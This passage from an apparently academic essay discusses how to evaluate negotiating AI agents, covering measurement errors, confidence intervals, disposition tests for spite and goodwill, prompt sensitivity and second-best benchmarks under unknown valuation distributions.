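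The evaluator also needs to check that recorded failures were real. Albayaydh and Zhao found that their software had missed some agreements in free conversation. After they corrected the errors, one model's success rate was about 97%, and the gap between free conversation and a structured format was much smaller than first appeared. Bergemann and colleagues avoided this problem by having agents make binding offers through separate commands, so no one had to guess whether a price in a message was an offer.

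Small samples make many differences uncertain. Albayaydh and Zhao's other model succeeded in 28 of 30 free conversations and in all 30 structured ones. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 79–98% and 89–100%, overlap considerably.

An interval can also leave out part of the uncertainty. Erdogan and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling the pairs of valuations, which shows how much a result depends on the cases chosen but not, as they acknowledge, how much a model's answers would vary if it were given the same case again. An evaluator can measure both by running each pair several times and resampling the pairs together with all their repetitions.

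### Tests of disposition

A low score relative to the second best, even over many meetings, shows only that agents missed gains they could have achieved. To test whether they were unwilling to cooperate, an evaluator needs situations in which self-interest and hostility lead to different choices.

The simplest test is a profitable final offer. Suppose a buyer values an object at $70 and knows that the seller values it at $40. He can accept a final price of $65 or leave with nothing. If he refuses, he gives up $5 and deprives her of $25. For a buyer who cares only about the two sides' profits, refusing makes sense if each dollar she gains bothers him at least as much as losing 20 cents. An evaluator can vary the price to estimate how strong the hostility is. The mildly spiteful buyer in the earlier table would refuse any price above $64.

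But the buyer may have refused because the price seemed unfair. Albayaydh and Zhao cite experiments in which people reject low offers, and studies that found similar behavior in language models unless the prompt told them to act as purely rational maximizers. To distinguish this motive from spite, the evaluator can set the price by a random draw. A buyer who refuses to punish greed then has nobody to punish, but a spiteful buyer can still hurt the seller by refusing. The agent may also have miscalculated its profit, followed a client's instruction to demand a minimum margin, or tried to build a reputation for toughness. To check for these, the evaluator can ask the agent to state its profit first, give it no minimum margin, and tell it that nobody will learn what it did.

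Another test is whether an agent refuses to disclose something when disclosure is free, provable and harmless to its own side. The last condition matters because disclosing a valuation usually hurts the side that discloses it. In Erdogan and colleagues' two-message negotiations, GPT-5.1 sellers that moved first took 68.8% of the gains when they were told only that a deal was worthwhile, and 97.3% when both sides were told the exact valuations. A buyer who hides his valuation from such a seller is protecting his share of the gains.

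To remove this disadvantage, the evaluator can fix the price in advance. For example, a seller has committed to a price of $50 and must decide whether to spend $2 bringing the object to a buyer. The buyer values it at $40, so he will not buy it, and he can prove this at no cost. If he stays silent, she may waste the $2. A self-interested buyer would be indifferent between disclosing his valuation and staying silent, so the evaluator offers him 10 cents to disclose it, which he forgoes if he stays silent.

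An agent might still refuse out of a habit of confidentiality, which many clients would want. It might also doubt that the price is fixed, or worry that other sellers will learn the valuation. The evaluator can include the client's explicit permission in the prompt, guarantee that nobody else will see the proof, and ask the agent what price it would pay after disclosing. If the agent still refuses, the refusal is better evidence of hostility.

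The third test takes place before anyone draws a valuation. In the uniform example, the evaluator offers two agents a choice between the sealed-offer auction and the efficient d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet rule, which takes effect only if both accept it. Each agent expects $7.03 from the linear equilibrium of the auction and $8.33 from the efficient rule. An agent that rejects the rule lowers each agent's expected gain by $1.30.

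But an agent may have a selfish reason to reject the efficient rule. If it expects its opponent to bid honestly in the auction, it can earn $10.68 there by shading. It may also dislike the risk of drawing a valuation at which the rule loses it money, or it may not understand the rule or trust the other side to follow it. The evaluator can use an opponent that is known to shade, explain the expected gains, and enforce the payments automatically. Offering the agent a simple gamble over the same amounts would show whether it avoids risk in general.

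A purely self-interested agent would pass all three tests, so passing them does not show goodwill. To test for it, the evaluator can change the fixed payment under the efficient rule so that one agent expects $6.83 and the other $9.84. The first agent then loses 20 cents compared with the auction, while the second gains $2.81. If the first agent understands this and still accepts, it apparently values each dollar the other agent gains at 7 cents or more of its own money.

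The agents' instructions can also determine the result. Erdogan and colleagues told every agent to maximize its own gains. They counted counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain while lowering both the other side's gain and the total gain. In markets that gave one side more opportunity to do this, GPT-6 Sol made an average of 0.63 such counteroffers per negotiation when it knew only the other side's ranking of the goods, and 1.50 when it knew the exact values. The model used the extra information as its instructions required, so the increase is poor evidence of what it would do without those instructions.

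Liang and Xu likewise found that the patience stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation their experimental design explained in how agents divided the gains. An evaluator should therefore repeat each disposition test with several prompts, including one that does not tell the agent whose gains to maximize. If an agent is hostile under only one wording, the result may reflect the prompt more than the model.

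### Whether the second best excuses selfishness

Dividing by the second best might seem to set the standard too low, because the second best assumes self-interested traders. Two agents that shade their offers and lose 16% of the possible gains get a perfect score, although honest agents would have lost nothing.

A score of 1 means only that the agents did as well as self-interested traders can. Anyone who wants to hold agents to a higher standard can compute a benchmark for it. For example, if each agent should value a dollar for the other side at 50 cents, the best the pair can achieve in the uniform example is 97.2% of the first best, or $16.20 per meeting. Against that benchmark, a self-interested pair that had scored 1 would score 0.87.

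The fair standard depends on who could have acted differently. A single agent bargaining for a client cannot make its counterpart honest, and it may lose the client's money if it alone is honest. A company that runs the agents on both sides can make both of them honest. That company can attain the first best, so a loss of 16% is a defect in its system that private information does not excuse. An evaluator can therefore justifiably give each agent a perfect score and the company a lower one, based on the same two transcripts.

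### Unknown priors outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns the valuations or announces their distribution. An evaluator may be able to estimate them, as Larsen did for used cars, but the estimates will be uncertain and may differ from the agents' own beliefs.

The score can depend heavily on the distribution. Suppose a pair of agents achieves 90% of the first best. If the second best is 84% of the first best, as in the uniform example, the pair scores 1.07. If the second best is 99%, as for the Craigslist items in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the pair scores 0.91. An evaluator who cannot rule out either distribution should report the whole range and not claim the agents did better or worse than self-interested traders could.

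When the two valuations are independent, the second best is at least half of the first best, whatever their distributions. Agents that average less than half of the first best over many negotiations have therefore lost gains that a better procedure or better play could have saved. This test still requires an estimate of the first best, and it detects only very large losses.

The final-offer test requires even less information. The evaluator needs only the client's valuation and a record showing that the offer was final. A buyer's agent that refuses a final offer of $65 for something its client values at $70 has given up $5, regardless of the seller's valuation or the distribution of valuations. The test doesn't settle which of the rival explanations accounts for the refusal.
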